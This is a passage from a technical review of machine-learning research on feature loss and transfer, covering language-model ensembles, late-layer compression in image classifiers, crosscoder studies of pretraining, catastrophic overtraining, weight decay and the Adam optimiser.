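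The team also tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics. The best single model trained directly on the web text had 1.4 billion weights and averaged 60.7%, though a smaller one trained partly on text generated by an ensemble's members averaged 62.2%. An ensemble of five models with 1.5 billion weights in total averaged 63.0%, and an ensemble of five with 1.4 billion each averaged 64.4%. Each score had a standard error of about 0.7 points. Although the questions look quite different from web text, models with a lower validation loss generally did better on them, so the ensembles' gains could be the size their in-distribution gains would predict, as with Abe and colleagues' classifiers.

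In another test, the team continued training an existing model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, but it used the original settings, which the team had improved for the smaller dataset. The team didn't include a larger single model, so these results don't show whether one would do as well as the ensemble.

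### The error that members share

Most language models are trained on far more text than this. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the gain from ensembling across public models with 7 million to 671 billion weights. They tested on text from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on it.

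Even a perfect model couldn't always predict a writer's next word, so some loss, $E$, is irreducible. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the ensemble's. The reducible loss then splits in two:

$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}}-E)}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

Ensembling removes only the spread. The members share the rest of the error, perhaps because they are all too small or all learned from the same data, and averaging can't remove it. For example, three models with 1.28 billion weights each had an average loss of 0.510 per byte of text, and their ensemble had 0.496. With $E$ at its estimated value of 0.317, the reducible loss was 0.193, and the ensemble removed 0.014 of it, or 7%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that three members remove two-thirds of what an unlimited number would, so an unlimited number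 would remove about 11%.

As the number of weights $N$ grows, the spread falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the shared error roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$. The last column gives the projected share of the reducible loss that an unlimited ensemble would recover if each member had a trillion weights. Its ranges reflect only the uncertainty in $E$.

| Models | $\gamma$ (spread) | $\alpha$ (shared error) | Projected share recovered |
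|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web corpus | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma corpus | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Qwen, pairs from two generations | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Small models that read single bytes | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

In the second row, a model with ten times as many weights has 31% less spread but 43% less shared error. Ensembling therefore removes a larger share of the total as models grow, although the total itself shrinks. The trend depends on the estimate of $E$, and for the public models it would reverse if $E$ were well below the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible. Even if the projections are right, most of the error at a trillion weights would still be shared by all the members.

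A growing share doesn't yet make an ensemble the better purchase. Consider two models with $N$ weights each and one with $2N$, all trained on the same data. If the part of a single model's loss that depends on size is $aN^{-\eta}$, and the pair's spread is $\tfrac12 cN^{-\gamma}$, the pair wins when

$$\tfrac12\,cN^{-\gamma}>a\,(1-2^{-\eta})\,N^{-\eta}.$$

The left side is the gain from pairing, and the right side is the gain from doubling the size. Since $\gamma$ is smaller than $\eta$, the left side shrinks more slowly, so the pair must eventually outperform the single network of twice the size if both laws continue to hold.

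At the sizes Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, most ensembles did worse on ordinary text than a single larger network. Among their byte-reading models, an ensemble of three with 6.5 million weights each had a loss of 0.918, while one model with 21 million had 0.859. An ensemble of three with 51 million each had 0.795 (partly by interpolation), while one model with 170 million had 0.764, so the gap narrowed from 0.058 to 0.031. For pairs of Pythia models, the projected crossover lies somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member. The range is wide because the exponents are close. If they differ by 0.1, a 10% change in the ratio of $a$ to $c$ moves the crossover by a factor of about 2.6.

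One pair of DataDecide models, with 743 million weights in total, did beat a single model with 759 million trained on the same amount of data. But the single model was at an earlier stage of its training schedule, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The Stanford results differ mainly because of the data. A token is a little under five bytes, so the Stanford members' potential gain of 0.23 per token is roughly 0.05 per byte, or about 0.09 for members tuned for the ensemble. The comparable figure for public models of similar size was 0.025 to 0.030. Many passes over a small dataset evidently make the members' errors differ much more. So far, the ensemble does better when text is scarce, but a larger model is usually the better choice when there is plenty of text.

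Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that disagreement is redundant in language models. They used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict the size of the smaller models' errors at each point in a text. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement between the models explained 54% of the variation, while one model's own uncertainty explained 10%. Disagreement was also the better predictor for the largest Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi models, but not for the byte-reading ones. Disagreement probably predicts error better because a language model can be uncertain when many next words are acceptable, as well as when it doesn't know which words are. Its own uncertainty doesn't separate the two cases, but models that have both learned the acceptable words should agree on them. A photograph usually has one right label, so the distinction matters less for the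 classifiers that Abe and colleagues studied.

### Chess, molecules, music and proofs

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their measurements on four kinds of specialised text: chess game records, chemical structures written as strings, folk tunes in letter notation, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. The spread was sometimes several times larger than on web text, though it still fell with model size. On these texts, many ensembles beat single models with the same total number of weights or the same training compute.

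This is the best evidence against extending Abe and colleagues' conclusion to language models. The ensembles mostly do worse than a larger model on web text but often do better on chess or chemistry, so they handle the shift better than their loss on web text would predict. But the test used only 32 passages of each kind, and some of the models may have seen similar material in training. A stronger test would plot each model's loss on chess against its loss on web text and check whether the ensembles fall below the line for single models.

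An ensemble can become less accurate even as the spread among its members grows, because the members themselves may become much worse. Suppose their average loss is 0.50 on web text with a spread of 0.02, and 1.00 on chess with a spread of 0.08. The spread is four times as large on chess, but the ensemble's loss still rises from 0.48 to 0.92.

An ensemble can also have a lower loss without changing any answers. Suppose two models give the move actually played probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and give the rest to one other move. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.25. The ensemble's loss is 1.39, compared with an average of 1.61 for its members, but both members and the ensemble predict the wrong move.

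Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement directly did little to improve their ensembles. They paired partly trained byte-reading models and, for the rest of training, gave one member of each pair a bonus for differing from the other. The spread of the pair's predictions grew to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former size, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread. As a result, the ensembles' predictions were hardly better than before, and at one of the four model sizes they were worse.

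## When and where features are lost

Larger networks and ensembles use more compute than necessary to obtain a feature that a single network has already computed, in an earlier layer or earlier in training. In image classifiers trained on few classes, late layers discard much of the information in earlier layers. In language models, some features fade during pretraining, but the best-known harm from long pretraining seems to come from features that are still present but break easily.

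### What late layers squeeze out

Masarczyk and colleagues found that deep image classifiers divide into two parts. In VGG-19, a plain convolutional network with 19 layers, a probe on the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the whole network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first seven layers, which they call the extractor, did nearly all of the class separation, while the other twelve, the tunnel, mostly compressed the extractor's output.

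They measured the compression by numerical rank, which counts the independent directions in which a layer's features vary noticeably. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along these directions (the singular values of the features' covariance matrix), then

$$\text{rank}=\#\{\,i:\sigma_i>10^{-3}\,\sigma_1\}.$$

In the tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Probes for ten other classes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and after that layer their accuracy dropped along with the rank.

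A low rank alone doesn't prove that information is lost. The rank excludes any direction whose standard deviation is less than about a thirtieth of the largest, but a probe could still use a feature in that direction by giving it a large weight. The fall in probe accuracy is better evidence, though a probe trained briefly or with weight decay may also miss such features.

The length of the tunnel depends on the number of classes the network learns. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, the tunnel began at layer 9 when the network learned three or five of the classes and at layer 17 when it learned all ten. A network that learns to distinguish more classes apparently keeps more features into later layers.

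In VGG-19, the rank of the later layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps and stayed low, so gradual loss can't explain the compression. The network had learned very little by then, so these layers must have lost mainly the random mixtures of the input that untrained weights pass on. Hermann and Lampinen found something similar in 2020, when shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than it had been with random weights. In such cases, "dropped" and "never formed" are both partly right, because the late layers lose features that the architecture provided without training and don't learn anything as general to replace them.

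Another experiment distinguishes features that the tunnel removes from features that the earlier layers lack. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. They then trained a new output layer for those classes, which reached 56.1% when placed after the tunnel from the first stage of training and 74.4% when placed directly on the extractor. So the extractor's output still contained many useful features that the tunnel removed. Some of these may be features learned for the second five classes that also help classify the first five.

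The tunnel resembles neural collapse, a pattern first described in 2020. If training continues after a classifier has reached 100% accuracy on its training data, the features of all images in a class converge to the same point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. With $c$ classes, the points occupy $c-1$ dimensions. For the bird classifier, which has two classes, this would leave a single dimension, with every landbird at one end and every waterbird at the other, so no new output layer could tell two species of gull apart. Real networks don't collapse completely, and the tunnel forms much earlier in training than neural collapse does.

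### How the softmax temperature drives compression

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, trace the compression to the last step of the network, which turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. For logits $e_1,\dots,e_c$ and a temperature $T$, the softmax function gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(e_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k/T)}.$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at $T=1$ but only 0.505 at $T=100$. Raising the temperature has the same effect as shrinking all the logits.

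The compression then develops as follows:

1. If the logits are small compared with the temperature, every class gets nearly the same probability, and the loss on every image is close to $\ln c$.
2. The network can lower the loss only by making its logits much larger.
3. It does this partly by aligning its layers, so that each layer amplifies the direction that is already strongest in the layer before.
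4. This growth multiplies from layer to layer. If each of eight layers doubles one direction and enlarges another by a factor of 1.2, the first ends up about 60 times as large as the second.
5. A few directions dominate, and the numerical rank falls. The gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the layer's input, so later training has trouble restoring the rest.

A classifier can still work despite this because softmax needs very few dimensions. Suppose the classes sit at equal distances around a circle, and each class's logit measures how closely an image's position matches that class's direction. The right class always gets the highest logit, and if the logits are large enough, it gets nearly all the probability. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, though the networks they trained used far more.

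The table compares ordinary training with training at a high temperature. Transfer loss is the drop in probe accuracy on other data from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best layer's accuracy. Rank refers to the rank of the logits.

| Training data | Network | Rank, ordinary | Rank, high temperature | Transfer loss, ordinary | Transfer loss, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
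| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| All of ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

Accuracy on the original classes could be about the same at both temperatures, so it can't be used to detect the damage. Rank doesn't fully explain the damage, because on CIFAR-10 the transfer loss nearly doubled while the rank of the logits stayed at 9. The number of features per layer doesn't fully explain it either. Early convolutional layers usually have more features than late ones, which helps a probe, but in a network whose eight hidden layers all had 2,048 units, the transfer loss was 67% even with ordinary training.

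A compressed network reaches almost its full accuracy before the last layers, so engineers could remove those layers. It is also better at flagging unfamiliar pictures. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 ranked a random CIFAR-10 picture as less familiar than a random CIFAR-100 picture 62% of the time, and a high temperature raised this to 76%.

Lowering the temperature is a less reliable remedy. VGG-19 starts with much smaller logits than the ResNets and compresses heavily even at $T=1$. A lower temperature kept more of its deep layers useful, but it didn't help networks that start with very small weights, which already have a low rank before training.

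The 5% transfer loss for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is the most relevant figure for the wider dispute. Zhang and Bottou used the same architecture and dataset in their concatenation experiments, where four networks beat one by 8.6 points on iNaturalist. If the features that the single network lacked had been in its earlier layers, its last layer should have transferred much worse than its best one. The network more likely had no good version of them at any layer, although iNaturalist may be a harder test than the data behind the 5% figure.

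### Following features through training

The snapshot experiment suggested that networks lose features over time, but it didn't identify which ones. Language model researchers have a tool for this called the crosscoder. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns. But dictionaries fitted separately to two snapshots have no common numbering, so entry 500 in one may not correspond to entry 500 in the other.

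A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the snapshots at once. Let $\mathbf{x}_c$ be the layer's activity in snapshot $c$ on a given piece of text. The crosscoder computes a single list of entry strengths $\mathbf{f}$ from all the snapshots together, and then reconstructs each snapshot from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,\mathbf{x}_c+\mathbf{b}\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_c.$$

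ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a penalty during fitting keeps most strengths at zero. For each snapshot $c$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$ gives the entry's direction. An entry has faded if its column is long for an early snapshot and close to zero for a late one.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to the middle layer of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, using snapshots taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. They estimated how much removing each entry would change the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The table gives each snapshot's share of an entry's total effect.

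| What the entry responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Detectors for single word pieces mostly faded, and detectors for grammatical categories took their place. The model's accuracy on these choices rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the entries it relied on kept changing.

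This turnover isn't clearly a loss. A model that recognises plural nouns in general may no longer need a separate detector for "-ans". In the last row, the model is unlikely to have forgotten "man" after 4 billion tokens and learned it again later. It probably relied on other entries for the task in between, so the shares measure what the model uses, which may not be everything it represents. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the entries by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

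In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activity. They followed the rows of the output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in a language model's vocabulary, through 32 snapshots of each of four models. In the three Pythia models, the rows reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. After that the models differed. Some of the crosscoder's entries faded early in the two smaller Pythia models, but nearly all persisted in the one with 6.9 billion weights. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, most entries emerged late.

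In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of entries peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when He and colleagues left out the snapshots before step 256. So hardly anything in that output layer looks like a feature that training built up over a long period and then discarded.

An entry can also fade while a linear probe can still read the feature. There are several reasons:

- The dictionary is only approximate. He and colleagues' dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the weights, and a faint feature may be in the remainder.
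- The penalty favours using few entries, so the crosscoder may replace one entry with a combination of others. A probe can add up the same combination.
- The length of an entry's direction measures how much it contributes, and a probe can amplify a small contribution.
- A dictionary of output weights covers what the model expresses, and its last layer may contain more.

He and colleagues observed the last of these directly. At step 512 of training, a probe on the last layer of the largest Pythia model could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes on the words alone also stayed near chance, so the model must have computed the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same gap between having a feature and using it when they studied image classifiers, but here the gap was largely temporary,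 and on several tasks the output caught up later in training.

### Language models that train for too long

If pretraining gradually discarded useful features, longer pretraining might make models worse starting points for new tasks. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a pattern like this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. Afterwards, the snapshot with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did about 3% worse than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It did no better than a snapshot with half as much pretraining. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, at least up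 to 3 trillion tokens.

They attribute this to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. To test the explanation, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, the longer the pretraining, the more the model's predictions of ordinary web text worsened. Beyond some point, this extra damage outweighs the gain from more pretraining.

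They also prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the number of inputs and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the loss, but noise can then damage that feature, which adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Suppose $2d\gamma^2=0.1$. A feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss by up to 0.9, while one of strength 0.05 raises it by at least 0.0025. Overtraining begins when the network learns features so weak that they add more to the loss than they remove. In this account, the overtrained network has more features than its earlier snapshots, whereas discarding would leave it with fewer.

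Researchers in 2026 mostly confirmed the effect but disputed its cause. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the effect to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. Lower rates let the weights settle where the loss is sharper, meaning it rises more steeply when the weights change. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and shot up when the rate fell, and forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The falling learning rate also can't be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models, and those with more pretraining were still more sensitive.

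Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained language models without lowering the learning rate. Their models were worse before fine-tuning but better after it. After fine-tuning, they beat the best of the usual schedules by 0.3 points with 1 billion weights and 1.1 points with 8 billion. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model's lead was 0.7 points. The gains were small but appeared in every comparison.

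Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reproduced the growing sensitivity in models of 20 to 150 million weights (the team overlaps with the 2025 one, so this isn't a fully independent replication). If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, the loss rises by roughly

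$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa.$$

Moving the weights half as far does a quarter of the damage, and halving the curvature halves the damage. When Watts and colleagues pretrained a model with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss and fine-tuned it on computer code, its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when the two models had the same pretraining loss. A model can therefore learn more without becoming more fragile, although the linear theory might suggest otherwise.

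How training switches from one task to the next also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a gradual switch from pretraining to instruction data reduced the harm from overtraining in OLMo-1B, as did mixing in some pretraining text throughout. This suggests that some of the harm occurs during fine-tuning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that in OLMo and MultiBERT, an older language model, longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances, whereas in small vision models it had the opposite effect.

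### Lost features and lost plasticity

"Harder to fine-tune" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

| What has gone wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The network has lost features | A new linear classifier on the frozen network does worse than one on an earlier snapshot |
| The network has lost plasticity | After fine-tuning, it does worse on new examples of the new task |
| The network's features are fragile | After fine-tuning, it does worse on what it could do before |

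Overtraining is mainly an example of the third case. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting ordinary web text for four of the six datasets, and worse at the new task for two. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its performance on that task, but it also lost more of its other abilities.

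The drops on AlpacaEval and the two datasets are signs of lost plasticity, but Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because each step of fine-tuning changes their representations more. The disagreement is partly about what "plasticity" means. They compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples, which doesn't measure how well a model handles new examples of the task. A network whose representations change easily may learn quickly and still end up performing worse.

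None of this is good evidence that pretraining discards features. The overtrained OLMo-1B did better than its earlier snapshots before fine-tuning and worse only afterwards, so most of the damage happened during fine-tuning. An average score could still hide the loss of a few features. Because the OLMo snapshots are public, a direct test would take fairly little compute. It would train the same set of linear probes on the snapshots at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, before any fine-tuning, and look for features that the later one represents less well.

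## Whether regularisation and the optimiser destroy or protect features

Luo and colleagues found that weight decay speeds up the erasure of unused abilities during fine-tuning. In pretraining experiments, weight decay made the frozen features of small image classifiers much worse for a new task, but it made language models better at learning new tasks.

### Two results on weight decay

Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100. They then swapped the two datasets. The table gives percent accuracy.

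| Network trained on | Tested on | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, new classifier | 49.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, new classifier | 78.9 | 75.9 |

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 20.5. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 points and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 3.0. A network probably needs more features to separate 100 classes than to separate ten, so fewer of them are redundant. CIFAR-10 is also easier to classify, which could hide some of the damage. Only the last layer was probed, so the missing features may have survived in earlier layers, as they did in the networks that Masarczyk and colleagues studied.

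Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of language models, varying only the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions. The usual ratio for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute is about 20 training tokens per weight, and a ratio of 140 is far above that.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens per weight | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
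|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.5 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.5 | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best model after fine-tuning had more weight decay than the default of 0.1. The last row is the most surprising, because both models with higher decay were worse than the default model before fine-tuning but noticeably better after it. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered accuracy on five general benchmarks from 61% to 60%. Raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706 and lowered accuracy to 56%. With 20 tokens per weight, there was hardly any conflict between performance before and after fine-tuning, since a decay of 1.0 also raised benchmark accuracy by about a point in the three groups for which Han and colleagues report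 it.

The result is fairly robust. Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 versions of one OLMo-2 model, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. More weight decay in pretraining helped throughout. However, they tried only three pretraining decay values for the largest model and four for the longest runs, so the best values in those cases are approximate. The more plastic models also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

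### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

One possible explanation is that weight decay removes features but fine-tuning can rebuild them. The best evidence for this comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They then tested the networks on eight other datasets, either by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole network.

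They also measured class separation, which compares the average distance between two images of the same class with the average distance between any two images:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

The measure is 1 when all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction, and near 0 when the features of images in one class are as far apart as those of images in general. The table shows six of the nine objectives. Cars contains images of car models, and Pets contains images of cat and dog breeds.

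| Training objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average of eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing (slightly uncertain labels) | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Dropout before the output layer | 77.5 | 0.46 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Extra penalty on output weights | 77.7 | 0.57 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
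| Cosine softmax (scores from angles only) | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative training objective did better than ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet, but worse on most of the other datasets when the features were frozen. Objectives that separated the classes more tended to transfer worse on average (rank correlation −0.93). Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference in transfer. The networks differed mainly in their last third, which is also what fine-tuning changes most.

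Pets, the exception in the table, supports this account. Transfer to Pets barely worsened, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new output layer for the ImageNet classes using only 40,000 images, the networks with more class separation did better. Their features had specialised in the original classes, which helps when the new task shares them. Across different temperatures of the cosine softmax, more class separation again came with worse transfer, which agrees with the later work on softmax temperature.

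So the 20.5-point drop that Zhang and Bottou reported might largely vanish if someone fine-tuned the same networks on CIFAR-100. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen features, to tell positive from negative film reviews and to sort news articles into four topics. Models with more weight decay generally gave higher probe accuracy, at every layer and in all five groups, so their features tended to be better before any fine-tuning.

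These probes are a limited test of whether training discards features. Sentiment and topic help to predict the next word in almost any text, so they are hardly redundant during pretraining, and the gradient should maintain them even under strong weight decay. A probe for something rarely useful, such as the metre of a poem, would test something closer to the case Zhang and Bottou describe. Han and colleagues also point out that the link between better probes and better fine-tuning is only a correlation.

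### Passes, layers and strength

The two experiments also differ in how many times the network trains on the same data. An image classifier usually trains on each CIFAR picture many times, until it labels almost all of them correctly. The gradient is then too small to do much to maintain a redundant feature, while weight decay continues to shrink it. Han and colleagues' models trained on their text about once, and no model predicts every next word correctly, so the gradient never became that small. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither experiment varied the number of passes over the data. The Stanford team did train language models on the same data many times, and found that strong weight decay helped a single model, though ensemble members did better with less. But the team didn't test how useful the models' features were when frozen.

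Decay on the output layer also acts differently from decay on the layers below. If the output weights must stay small, a network can make confident predictions only by moving the features of different classes further apart. Results from image models conflict. Kornblith and colleagues' extra penalty on the output weights cut frozen accuracy on Cars by 10 points. But Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, found that strong decay on the output layer alone improved transfer. They pretrained image classifiers on 300 million images, then fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet using five examples per class. The strong decay lowered accuracy on the pretraining task but raised it on ImageNet.

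Zhai and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between classes help when there are few examples to learn from, but Kornblith and colleagues suspect that the two tasks shared classes. Such overlap is likely, because the larger version of the private pretraining dataset has about 30,000 labels. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) repeated the experiment with the weight decay of all other layers fixed at 0.01. The best decay for the output layer was usually higher for new tasks than for pretraining, but it varied so much between tasks that no single pretrained network suited them all. Han and colleagues didn't vary the output layer's decay separately, so we don't know whether the same happens in language models.

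The strength of the decay is harder to compare than the numbers suggest. How far a weight shrinks depends on the decay $\lambda$, the learning rate $\gamma_t$ at each step $t$ and the number of steps. A weight that received no gradient at all would end training at about

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t\gamma_t\Big)$$

times its initial size. In Han and colleagues' shorter OLMo-2 runs, there were about 14,300 steps with an average learning rate of roughly 0.00022. With the default decay, such a weight would keep about 73% of its size, and with a decay of 1.0 about 4%. In the run with seven times as much text, the default decay alone would leave somewhere between 2% and 14%. The default may thus be too weak to do much in a short run, which would explain why the best value falls as training gets longer. "More decay than the default" doesn't necessarily mean a lot of decay. Zhang and Bottou, for their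 part, compared only one positive value with zero, and a weaker decay might have kept most of the gain on CIFAR-10 at a lower cost in transfer.

The effect of weight decay also depends on when it is applied. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models did best when weight decay acted only early in training. (Muon is an optimiser for large models.) In a model with 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first 44% of training gave a final loss 0.0275 lower than no decay and 0.0264 lower than the best constant decay tested. The whole advantage appeared after the decay had stopped. Decay during only the first tenth of training also beat both alternatives at every size tested. Early decay probably keeps the weights in a state from which the model can learn more, which is close to what Han and colleagues mean by plasticity. If decay mainly destroyed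 useful features, it is hard to see why a model should benefit from it long afterwards. But these results concern pretraining loss, and a model can lose features that don't help to lower that loss.

### Adam and gradient descent

Language models and small image classifiers usually train with different optimisers. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and changes the weight by

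$$-\gamma\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far. Adam moves both by the same amount, because it divides by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and this removes the gradient's size and leaves its sign. A weak but consistent feature should therefore have a better chance of being learned with Adam than with gradient descent.

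Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Rich and the Simple* that this can happen. Their data are points in a plane. One class forms a single round cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates.

For a neuron that points to the right, both right-hand clusters contribute to the gradient, and the vertical parts of their contributions nearly cancel. Under gradient descent, the small remainder has no lasting effect, and every neuron ends up pointing left or right, which makes the boundary a straight vertical line. A version of Adam without running averages uses only the sign of the gradient, so the small remainder counts as much as the horizontal part. Half of the neurons then settle on the two diagonals,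 and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In an experiment with 5,000 points and a standard loss, Adam's boundary also bent, but its accuracy was only 0.32 points higher.

The differences were larger on some datasets with spurious features. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit agreed with the vehicle type in 95% of the training images.

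| Dataset | Output layer | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Original | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Retrained on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |
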